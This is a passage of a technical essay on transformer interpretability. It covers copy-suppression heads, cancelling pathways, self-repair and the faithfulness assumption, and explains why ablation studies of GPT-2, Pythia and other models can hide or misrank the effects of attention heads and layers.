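Examining a head's weights provides a check that doesn't depend on the choice of text. One set of weights determines what the head writes after attending to a token, and another determines where it attends.

For the first, McDougall and colleagues computed a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

W_U · W_OV · E

In the matrix W_U W_OV E, each column of E represents one token after the first MLP, W_OV is the transformation the head applies, and W_U converts the result into logits. The entry in row i and column j is how much the head adds to the logit of token i when it attends only to token j, so the diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each diagonal entry should be among the most negative in its column. The diagonal entry is among the ten most negative of about 50,000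 for 84.7% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.9%.

Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the". The pattern also holds on real text. When head 10.7 put more than 10% of its attention on a word, that word was among the ten tokens it lowered most 78% of the time. In 42% of cases, the word was among those ten but another token was lowered more. Nine times out of ten, the token lowered most in those cases was a close relative of the word. For instance, when the head attends to "prisons", it mostly lowers "prison". So the head's target is often closer to a word than to an exact token.

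The second matrix has a row for each token the model might currently be predicting and a column for each token that might appear in the text. Each entry measures how strongly predicting the row's token draws the head's attention to the column's token. The diagonal entry is the largest in 95.7% of rows, so when the residual stream points towards a token, that same token usually attracts the head's attention more than any other.

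The head might also produce this result just by matching the current word with earlier copies of itself, since GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score predictions. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the predicted token's representation with the current word's. The diagonal entries then stood out much less, so the head seems to match on what the model predicts.

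### Deleting everything except copy suppression

A head's weights can show what it would do with clean inputs, but the actual residual stream contains many signals at once. McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced head 10.7 with a version that could only do copy suppression and measured how much of the head's effect remained.

A head's output is a sum with one term for each position it attends to. This sum was filtered in two steps. The first keeps only the terms from tokens in the text that the earlier layers predict most strongly at the current position (the top 5%) and replaces the other terms with their averages. The second keeps only the part of each remaining term that lowers the score of the token it comes from. For "All's fair in love and", this leaves the reduction in the score of "love" that comes from attending to "love".

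They compared the result with ablating the head's direct effect completely. Their measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the filtered head) / (divergence with the head ablated)

Both divergences compare the altered model with the original, averaged over OpenWebText. With both filters, the head keeps 76.9% of its effect. It keeps 95.2% with only the first filter and 81.1% with only the second, so most of the loss comes from restricting what the head writes. In the 1% of completions where ablating the head changes the predictions most, the head with both filters keeps 88.1% of its effect.

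The 76.9% figure depends on the measure used, KL divergence, which gives little weight to tokens that already have a low probability, even though changing the probability of one of them can alter the loss a lot if it turns out to be the correct token. The filtered head keeps 82% of the effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change at each token, regardless of direction. Many other heads in the last three layers also keep more than half of their effect after the same kind of filtering, so the natural baseline is above zero. Head 10.7 keeps the most, which supports the explanation, but its lead over the other heads is smaller than one would expect from the 76.9% figure alone.

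It is also unclear exactly what the head reads. In a stricter experiment, McDougall and colleagues computed the head's attention using only the part of the residual stream that points towards each token in the text, which recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related forms of each word and a learned adjustment for every token raised this to 61%. The head evidently also uses something else in the stream, which the researchers haven't identified.

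### Why the same head hurts on one task and helps overall

Suppressing the copied word hurts the prediction on the IOI sentences, where the name that earlier heads copy is correct, but helps on "All's fair in love and", where the copied word is wrong. The head works the same way in both cases. It responds when the model predicts a word that already appears in the text, and it has no separate information about whether that prediction is correct.

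A rough calculation shows how this can lower the average loss. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and the head always takes 2 off the score of the copied one. If the model wrongly copies "love" and it leads the correct word, "war", by 1, the model gives "war" a probability of 27%, for a loss of 1.31. With the head, "war" leads by 1 and gets 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. Suppose instead that the model has correctly copied "Mary", which leads "John" by 4. The head cuts the lead to 2, the probability of "Mary" falls from 98% to 88%, and the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.13. The head therefore lowers the loss by 1.0 when the copy is wrong and raises it by only 0.11 when the copy is right, so with these numbers it would lower the average loss even if the model copied correctly eight times for every mistake.

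Ablating head 10.7's direct path to the output raises GPT-2 small's average loss of about 3.03 by 0.01, while ablating its indirect paths adds only 0.0016. The head hurts almost as many completions as it helps, so its average benefit comes from the cases where it helps a lot. It would seem to work against the model if studied only on IOI, and to correct the model's mistakes if studied only on the completions it improves most.

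### The offsetting path

Both negative heads are easy to find because each has one of the largest direct effects on the IOI logit difference, with the opposite sign to the name movers'. When Wang and colleagues ablated both heads in their circuit, its logit difference rose from about 3.1 to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56.

The two heads partly compensate for each other. Ablating 11.10 alone inside the circuit raised the score only to 3.13, and ablating 10.7 alone raised it to 3.27. McDougall and colleagues' explanation is that once 10.7 has pushed a prediction down, 11.10 has less to respond to, so 11.10 suppresses more when 10.7 is ablated. Ablating a single head can therefore understate a suppressor's effect too, but here the cause is redundancy between two heads that do the same thing.

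Path cancellation involves the heads whose work they undo. At the last word of an IOI sentence, 9.6 and 9.9 add to the score of "Mary" directly. They also make "Mary" the model's leading prediction, which draws 10.7's attention to that name and lowers its score. This makes two paths from the same heads to the same logit, with opposite signs. (Head 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.7, so 10.7 can't read its output, but 11.10 can.)

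McDougall and colleagues tested whether the suppression depends on the name movers by replacing only the input that the negative heads get from them, using values from sentences with unrelated names. Normally the negative heads attend much more to "Mary" than to the first "John". After the change, they barely distinguished the two names, with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Ablating the name movers therefore also removes part of the suppression, which is one source of the self-repair that researchers see on this task.

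### Copy suppression in other models

The name movers and negative heads of GPT-2 small would matter less if no other model had them. The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2024) compares heads from several model families on two tasks. On IOI, it measures how far each head lowers the right name's score. The other task uses repeated strings of random tokens, on which induction heads find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Other researchers had already noticed heads that lower that token's score instead, and McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads. If "Barack Obama" has appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Barack" again, an anti-induction head attends to "Obama" and lowers its score.

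Among heads that lowered the correct token on both tasks, those with a strong effect on one tended to have a strong effect on the other. Random strings contain no names or grammar, so a single general mechanism explains this better than two specialized ones. The comparison included models as large as Pythia-6B. Pythia models are trained without dropout, the random switching-off of units that Wang and colleagues had suggested as a cause of redundancy in GPT-2.

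Ortu and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2, along with three heads in Pythia-6.9B, favor true answers over false statements in the prompt. They interpreted these as factual recall heads that suppress the copying of falsehoods. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* Their prompts state something false, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then repeat the sentence up to its last word. GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 such prompts. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by ten raised this to 5,274.

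They then replaced the false statements with true ones. With the heads again strengthened tenfold, both models repeated the true answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead. The heads therefore suppress whatever the model is about to copy, whether or not it is true. GPT-2's improvement also came largely from prompts whose subject contained the answer. It was right on 71% of those prompts and 23% of the others.

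Campregher and colleagues found two other heads in Pythia-6.9B that a search could easily miss. One of them, 24.5, favors the copied falsehood when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. As in the toy cases, these opposite effects nearly cancel when averaged. The head's average effect on the gap between the two answers is 0.03, but the standard deviation across prompts is 0.78.

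Heads that lower a score can also help on IOI. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the circuit that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia-160M. It includes a negative name mover, 9.1, and a copy-suppression head, 9.5, which both lower the right name, as well as heads that lower the repeated name and so improve the answer. (Head 10.7 in this model is an ordinary name mover, since the numbering carries no meaning from one model to another.)

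In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a helpful suppression head in the same model. Head 8.9 puts 93% of its attention on the second "John" and lowers that name's score. Replacing the head's output with an average reduces the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13. A search that keeps heads whose ablation lowers the logit difference would therefore keep 8.9, but it would drop head 10.7 in GPT-2.

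Dahiya and Blondin used checkpoints saved during Pythia's training to see when head 8.9 began to work. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model chose the right name over the repeated one only 32% of the time, worse than guessing. Some heads were already copying the repeated name to the output, but 8.9 gave less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention. By step 3,000, it gave 85%. Replacing only 8.9's weights in the early model with its final weights raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85. Copying also developed before suppression in the 410M and 1B versions of Pythia. They don't know whether suppression develops in response to the copying.

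Suppression can also happen in parallel with copying. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes very small models that learn to sort lists, in which one head copies tokens and another lowers the scores of the same tokens. Because the heads work in parallel, the second can't read the first's output, and it seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's result. This matches heads C and D in the earlier example, so ablating the copying head alone would reveal that head's full effect.

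In larger models the pattern is weaker and harder to assign to particular heads. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in Llama-2 7B and 13B, but with much smaller direct effects than in GPT-2. On IOI, the Llama-2 heads didn't divide into positive and negative ones, which suggests that these models solve the task differently. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments on false statements with Llama 3.1 8B. They found one head, 27.20, that strongly promoted the copied falsehood, while the contribution in favor of the true answer was spread over many heads. If suppression in large models is usually this diffuse, many small suppressors could together offset most of a copying head's effect without any one of them standing out.

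## Why would training produce pathways that cancel, and how common are they?

The negative heads in GPT-2 small offset much of what the name movers write. According to the usual defence of causal faithfulness, such offsetting should almost never happen. If that were true of trained networks, the negative heads would be a rare exception, and researchers could safely assume that a component with no measurable effect has no role.

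### Why exact cancellation has probability zero

Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved the theorem behind the defence of faithfulness for systems whose variables take finitely many values and for linear systems with Gaussian noise. An independence that the graph does not entail can hold only when the system's parameters solve a certain polynomial equation. In the linear triangle, for example, the first and third variables are independent only when α₁₃ + α₁₂α₂₃ = 0. The solutions form a surface in the three-dimensional space of coefficients, and a surface has no volume. A finite graph has only finitely many such surfaces, so coefficients drawn from any smooth distribution will miss them all with probability one.

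*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) extends the result to systems whose equations have no fixed form. These systems have no coefficients to draw, so the extended result is about how close distributions are to each other. Every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and every faithful distribution is surrounded by a region that contains only faithful ones.

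The theorem helps researchers only if a missing link is a better explanation for an independence than cancelling paths are. Soares and colleagues argue that it is, because a system could plausibly be built so that one variable has no effect on another, whereas two paths that cancel exactly would be a coincidence. In a transformer, though, a missing link would also be a coincidence, since a head has no direct effect on a logit only if its trained weights happen to multiply out to exactly zero. Near violations therefore matter more than exact zeros, and Meek had already suggested that the interesting difficulties in learning from data involve them.

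### Near misses among random coefficients

Caroline Uhler and colleagues, in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how much of the coefficient space lies close to a violation. They thickened each surface into a slab containing all the coefficients for which some partial correlation that ought to be nonzero is no larger than λ. Slabs do have volume, and a graph with many paths has many of them. With coefficients uniform between −1 and 1, their formulas give these minimum shares for graphs of ten variables:

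| Graph | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree (at most one path between any two variables) | 9% | 1% |
| Single loop | 37% | 4% |
| One source, eight intermediates, one target | over 99.9% | 64% |

λ should be about 1/√n, so the two columns correspond to roughly ten thousand and one million samples. Uhler and colleagues also simulated random graphs of ten variables, with two neighbours per variable on average. About 90% of the draws were near violations at λ = 0.01, and about 70% at λ = 0.001.

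Some of these near violations involve only weak links, which matter less. Excluding weak links, by repeating the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size, removed most of the near violations in trees. It made almost no difference in the graph with eight intermediates, because many paths can cancel in many ways even when each link is strong. That graph is the closest of the three to a transformer, where many later heads can read one head's output and then all write to the logits.

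The percentages overstate the risk for someone ablating a single head. A draw counts as a near violation if any partial correlation in the graph is too small, and a ten-variable graph has thousands of them. An ablation tests only the total effect on the output. In a single triangle with coefficients drawn from the same uniform distribution, the direct effect is larger than 0.5 in half of all draws, and in about 3% of those the indirect path brings the total effect below 0.1. If weights were random and each head had only one indirect path, ablation would therefore miss a head with a strong direct effect about one time in thirty.

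Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, reached a similar conclusion about neural causal discovery, which trains neural networks to infer a causal graph from data. They found that violations are likely at any reasonable dataset size and directly reduce the accuracy of the methods they tested. Even with small graphs and relatively large samples, the methods could not identify the true graph because of errors in estimating how well each candidate graph fit the data.

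### Cancellation by design

All of these calculations treat the coefficients as random draws. Mazaheri and colleagues object that coefficients in real systems often come from a process that tends to balance them. Engineers build control systems to hold a quantity steady, and evolution has produced biochemical pathways that compensate for one another, as in their three-gene example. They argue that cancellation may be unlikely in a randomly generated model but is very likely in practice.

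Trained weights are not random draws either, but training differs from natural selection in what it holds steady. A cell that survives the loss of a gene has an advantage, so selection can favour backup and compensation directly. A language model's training minimizes the error of its next-word predictions, and ordinary training never removes a head to see whether the model copes. (Dropout, which switches off random units, comes closest.)

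The loss depends on the sum of what the components write. Two heads that write +5 and −5 to the same logit produce the same loss as two heads that write nothing, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes the cancellation. On any single example, training pushes both heads' contributions to that logit in the same direction, so the heads can come to oppose each other only if they are active on different mixtures of examples.

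Suppose the model gives a copied word a 70% probability at the positions where head B is active, but the word comes next only half the time. The slope of the loss with respect to a word's logit is the model's probability for the word, minus 1 if that word came next. Averaged over B's positions, the slope is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so lowering the logit there lowers the loss. Training will make B's contribution more negative until the model's confidence matches how often the word appears. If the choice is between two words, this takes a contribution of about −0.85. An earlier copying head A is also active at many other positions where copying is usually right, so its contribution stays positive.

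Head B can therefore come to oppose head A without any pressure towards balance, because B corrects A's average behaviour in a subset of cases. This mechanism predicts partial offsetting, since it stops once the model is well calibrated on B's positions and nothing in it pushes A's total effect to zero. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which slightly lowers the loss on ordinary text, fits this account.

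### Writers and cancellers

Earlier researchers found that when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, adding up the outputs of certain heads gives a "function vector", which can make the model perform the task even on a prompt without examples. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026, not the Wang who led the study of Mary and John) asked whether all the heads sensitive to the task support the right answer or whether some oppose it.

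Each prompt contained four worked examples, each a pair of numbers from 0 to 7 followed by the label A or B, and then a fifth pair for the model to label. A hidden rule determined the labels, such as whether the two numbers add up to more than 7 (in the "hierarchical" task) or whether their sum is divisible by 3 (in the "modular" task). The models were Pythia-410M, 1B and 1.4B, which gives six combinations of model and task.

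For each combination, Wang first shortlisted 20 to 30 heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels or was especially large. Wang then compared pairs of prompts with the same question but different rules, and measured how much of the resulting change in the model's preference between A and B travelled along each head's direct path to the output. Wang called a head a writer if it carried at least 5% of the change in the right direction, and a canceller if it carried at least 5% in the wrong direction. Across the six combinations there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks.

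Wang then zero-ablated these fixed groups on 500 new prompts per combination. The first three columns of results show how much this changed the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, so a change of +0.29 multiplies the odds of the right label by about 1.3.

| Task and model | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without cancellers |
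|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In every row, removing the writers lowers the score for the right answer, and removing the cancellers raises it. In the first row the two groups balance almost perfectly, and a researcher who ablated all 14 heads together would conclude that they do nothing. The balance was less exact in other tests. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero, removing both groups shifted the score by −0.17. On five other samples of prompts, zero-ablating both groups shifted it by between −0.05 and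 −0.07.

The degree of balance also varies across the last three rows. In Pythia-1B on the modular task, the cancellers offset only about a fifth of the writers' effect.

The joint effect is within 0.09 of the sum of the separate effects, and the gap has no consistent direction. This would not happen if the cancellers were responding to the writers. In the toy example, head B responds to head A, and ablating both changes the score by −0.2 although their separate effects add up to +1.6. The writers and cancellers look more like heads C and D, which both read the prompt and push in opposite directions. In 23 of the 27 cases a canceller comes after some writer and could read its output, but additivity suggests that this matters little. The cancelling paths therefore begin at the examples in the prompt and run through the two groups separately.

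Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but these gains are hard to interpret because the models do little better than guessing between the two labels, which gives 50%. The labels may also be unbalanced. If every rule and every pair of numbers is equally likely, always giving the more common label would be right about 61% of the time on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular one. Some interventions may raise accuracy only by shifting the model towards that label. On the modular task, replacing the writers with their averages raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points even though it lowered the average score for the right label. The shifts in that score are better evidence of opposition than the changes in accuracy.

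Wang found that for 20 of the 27 cancellers, most of the effect on the answer came from the examples and the question. The cancellers pay less attention than the writers to the example labels and more to the commas and spaces between items, but this doesn't show that they add a fixed bias unrelated to the task. Attention only determines how much weight a position gets, and the content at that position determines what the head writes. In each combination, Wang kept the strongest canceller's attention fixed and shuffled which content went with which position. This removed 52% to 83% of its suppression.

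The group of Pythia-410M heads that acted as cancellers on the hierarchical task supports the right answer on an antonym task, where ablating the group lowers the right answer's logit by 1.56. On country capitals, the group suppresses the right answer again. "Canceller" therefore describes what a head does on a particular task, as "negative" does for the heads in GPT-2. The study doesn't include a test on ordinary text, so it can't show whether the cancellers are useful in the same way.

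Ranking heads by effect size can misrepresent how common cancellers and writers are. Wang took the 20 heads in each combination whose mean ablation moved the score most in either direction. On the hierarchical task, these included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. A researcher who studied only the hierarchical task could conclude that nearly all the important heads are suppressors, while one who studied only the modular task could conclude that almost none are.

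### Layers that undo the layer before

Wang's models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the study covers only attention heads. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for opposition between whole layers in larger models. A layer's contribution to the residual stream is a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. If each layer only added new information or reinforced existing information, the cosine similarities between layers' contributions would be zero or positive.

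In five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens, and some pairs reached −0.4. When two layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Two random vectors in the 4,096-dimensional stream of Llama 3.1 8B would typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

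To check that one layer responds to another, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's output and watched the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and weakening the output reduced the opposition. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output. This establishes an indirect path from the first layer through the second, with the opposite sign to the direct path.

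They also estimated how completely the second layer cancels particular directions. For small changes, a layer acts like a matrix that determines how much it adds or subtracts along each direction. A value of −1 means that the layer removes anything the previous layer wrote in that direction, and a value of 0 means that it leaves it alone. In pairs of layers with negative similarity, the values for the directions in which the first layer writes most strongly clustered around −1, with a smaller cluster around +0.5. In other pairs, they clustered around 0. For directions in the −1 cluster, cancellation is nearly total, so only the second layer has a chance to use what the first wrote.

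Patrawala and colleagues propose an explanation they call "propose and reject", in which a layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next layer deletes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write hundreds, thousands and millions as candidates, and the next might use the earlier digits to keep only one. Consistent with this, the opposition is strongest on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, and it increases with distance into a document. But they did not test the explanation. Their analysis measures only what the second layer does along the original direction, so that layer could instead be moving information to a different direction in the residual stream.

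The opposition between layers develops during training. In OLMo 7B there was no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but it had appeared in the middle layers by 21% and kept strengthening afterwards. Weight decay steadily shrinks weights, so it should shrink a pair of layers that write opposite vectors if their opposition serves no purpose. The pattern grew anyway, which suggests that it serves some function, though not which one.

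MLPs do most of this correcting. Their outputs oppose those of both the MLP and the attention heads in the preceding layer, while the attention outputs of different layers tend to reinforce one another. Searching for suppression only in attention heads would therefore miss much of it.

### How much of the opposition is aimed at anything?

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Mark Oskin measured how much opposing contributions cancel at the output of 18 models. Twelve of them, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, were trained by other organizations. For every MLP unit and every channel of every attention head, he calculated the amount it directly added to or subtracted from the logit of the predicted token. In the median model, the subtractions totaled seven times the net result, so a net contribution of 10 would consist of about +80 and −70.

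Random signs would produce a higher ratio of subtractions to net contribution than seven to one. A network the size of GPT-2 small has 46,080 such units and channels. If each contributed the same amount with a random sign, the net would typically be around 215 times one contribution and the subtractions would total around 23,000 times one contribution, a ratio of about 100. The ratio would be lower in practice because real contributions vary in size and predicted tokens are those with high totals. Still, one would expect thousands of components that write to a shared stream for unrelated reasons to produce a large total of opposing contributions.

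Oskin tested whether any of the subtraction targeted particular tokens. He used pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led the model to different confident predictions. In each passage, he compared the subtractions from the losing token with those from another token the model had considered. In each of the six models he tested this way, the ratio of subtractions to additions differed by no more than 0.02 between the two tokens. Removing the eight components that most lowered the losing token raised it about as much as doing the same for the other token raised that one. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token had a positive net contribution and lost only because the winner's was larger.

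He concludes that models have no circuits whose job is to say "not this token", and that most of the opposing mass comes from keeping the residual stream organized. Head 10.7 seems to conflict with this because it lowers the logits of specific words, but his comparison could miss it. Copy suppression acts on any word that the model is predicting and that appears earlier in the text. If both the losing token and the one he compared it with qualify, the head lowers both and the comparison shows no difference. A single head's effect would also be hard to see in a sum over tens of thousands of components. His result still counts against using the total opposing mass to measure how many suppression heads a model has.

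Much of the mass doesn't depend on the text. Oskin split each component's activity into its average and its variation around that average. He found that the average accounts for about three quarters of the mass in a model he trained with GPT-2 small's architecture, half in GPT-2 itself, and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. These constant offsets can cancel at the output without any component correcting another.

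### Does dropout cause it?

Dropout encourages a network to learn backup components, which might explain GPT-2's redundancy. Suppression doesn't require dropout, though, because copy-suppression heads and Wang's cancellers appear in Pythia models, which were trained without it.

Dropout may instead discourage opposition between neighbouring layers. The two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, both include dropout after each attention and MLP step, and the researchers suggest that this may be why. Dropout may plausibly make corrections unreliable. At a rate of 10%, a tenth of the numbers in the correcting layer's output are set to zero on each training step, which leaves the previous layer's unwanted output in place at those points. A model might do better not to write the unwanted output at all. But GPT-2 has strong negative heads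 despite dropout, so dropout can't prevent every kind of cancellation. The families also differ in data, size and training recipe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

There is better evidence for the role of the activation function, which determines how strongly an MLP unit fires for a given input, because Oskin trained models with different activation functions but the same depth, width, data and schedule. He counted how many components it takes to account for 90% of all contributions when subtractions count as much as additions. It took 16,403 components with softplus, a smooth function that never reaches zero, and 3,133 with ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input. The ReLU model had fewer opposing contributions but made worse predictions.

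## Which head does an ablation hide, the suppressor or the one it suppresses?

The three name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the logits and found several that hadn't stood out before. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

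The size of the drop depends on the prompts and the kind of ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name movers reduces a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight backup heads causes 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each group separately.

Researchers call this self-repair, meaning that later components offset part of the damage when an earlier one is ablated. Path cancellation produces the same measurements even though no head is repairing anything. In the toy example, ablating head A takes 2.0 off the score, but 1.8 of that is restored because head B has nothing left to suppress. Measurements of self-repair therefore combine heads that stop lowering the score with heads that start raising it.

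### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct effect on the score of the model's top answer and how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. They expected ablation to lower the score by at least the direct effect, since it might also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it lowered the score by less.

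Two changes accounted for the difference. When one attention layer was ablated, another a little further on contributed more than usual, which is known as the Hydra effect. The late MLPs, which normally push the top answer's score down, also pushed it down less. Where compensation was strongest, in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention layers did more of the compensating when an early layer was ablated. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from the MLPs lowering the score less.

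Chinchilla shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup heads. It's unclear why a model would learn self-repair when its components are never ablated in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training may occasionally break components and so reward robustness, but they didn't test this.

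They also wrote down the two mechanisms as equations. Let an early component contribute x to the output, with normal value u, and let a later one add a correction f:

y = x + f

In the case they call erasure, f = −x, so y is always zero. In the case they call self-repair in the strict sense, f is zero while x has its normal value and becomes u when x changes, so y is always u. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases, as it would with an exact suppressor or an exact backup, but the early component's contribution reached the output before the ablation only under strict self-repair.

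*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work studied whole layers on factual prompts. It defines a head's self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. By the same formula, head A in the toy example has a self-repair of 1.8.

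Self-repair appeared in every model family tested, mostly in the later layers, but it was erratic. For one head, the fraction restored varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. Some heads had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the effects of ablating them.

Part of the repair comes from arithmetic. Before computing logits, the network divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything that remains counts for more. If S′ is the new factor, then

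change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the LayerNorm scaling factor from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling has offset more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rescaling matters less for a logit difference, because the same ratio multiplies a smaller number. For the IOI task's logit difference of 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 restores only 0.07.

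The other mechanism they studied is suppression by neurons, which subtract part of what an earlier component adds, as head B does in the toy example. They looked at the tokens where a Llama-7B head had its largest direct effects. On more than 40% of them, at least one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer repaired a tenth or more of the effect on its own. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

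Rushing and Nanda thought circuit discovery could mostly tolerate self-repair. A few components matter far more than the rest, so reducing every measured effect by some fraction rarely changes which components rank highest. That argument fails if self-repair hides nearly all of one important head's effect and none of another's.

### The same head measured in two directions

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much is taken from each head in the IOI circuit. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts. The clean prompt had the usual two names, and the corrupted one had the same sentence structure with three new names and no repetition. Each head needs four runs of the model: clean, corrupted, clean with the head's corrupted output inserted, and corrupted with the head's clean output inserted. Writing Y for the logit difference, always between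 the clean prompt's two names, they define:

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the head corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, with the head clean) − Y(corrupted)

interaction effect = noising effect − denoising effect

A positive noising or denoising effect means the head helps the right answer. The interaction effect is how much the head's contribution depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt or the corrupted one. If the interaction is zero, noising and denoising give the same effect.

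| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 |
| 10.7 | negative head | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |
| 11.10 | negative head | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 |
| 8.6 | steers name movers off the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
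| 5.5 | helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |

Head 9.9 is the most important of the model's 144 heads when measured by denoising, but at least fifteen heads have larger effects under noising, the usual experiment. Corrupting head 9.6, one of the three name movers (the heads that copy the answer), raises the logit difference, so under noising it appears to work against the answer. Head 10.7, a negative head, has the largest noising effect of any head, in either direction. A search that ignored the sign of noising effects and dropped every head below 0.5 would keep both negative heads and discard all three name movers.

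The ablation hides the suppressed head because that head comes earlier in the network. When a researcher corrupts 9.9, two layers of heads and three MLPs can still react, and head 10.7 is one of those that do. The only heads after 10.7 are in layer 11. When the researcher corrupts 10.7, head 11.10 compensates by suppressing a little more, but most of the change reaches the output. Head 11.10 has no heads after it, and its two measurements are almost the same.

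The suppressors' effects depend on the output of the heads they suppress. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the noising effect of 10.7 went from −1.25 to +0.27, so the head that had done the most harm to the right answer now helped it slightly. Removing 8.6, which helps the name movers pick "Mary" over "John", halved the harm done by each negative head, from −1.25 to −0.62 for 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for 11.10.

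### How much of the interaction is suppression?

The −2.281 for head 9.9 is an interaction effect, which doesn't measure how much of the head's effect the suppressors cancel. In the earlier example, if head B always subtracts nine-tenths of whatever head A writes, corrupting A in the clean run lowers the output by 0.2. Restoring A in the corrupted run raises it by 0.2, because B subtracts nine-tenths there too. The interaction effect is therefore zero, even though B cancels most of what A writes.

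Now suppose B can suppress a name only if that name appears earlier in the text, as copy suppression requires. Corrupting A in the clean run still lowers the score by 0.2. But the corrupted prompt has different names, so when A's clean output promotes "Mary" in that run, B has no earlier "Mary" to attend to and doesn't lower the score. Denoising therefore gives the full 2.0, and the interaction is −1.8. These numbers closely resemble those for 9.9, and the missing name is probably a good part of the reason its denoising effect is so large.

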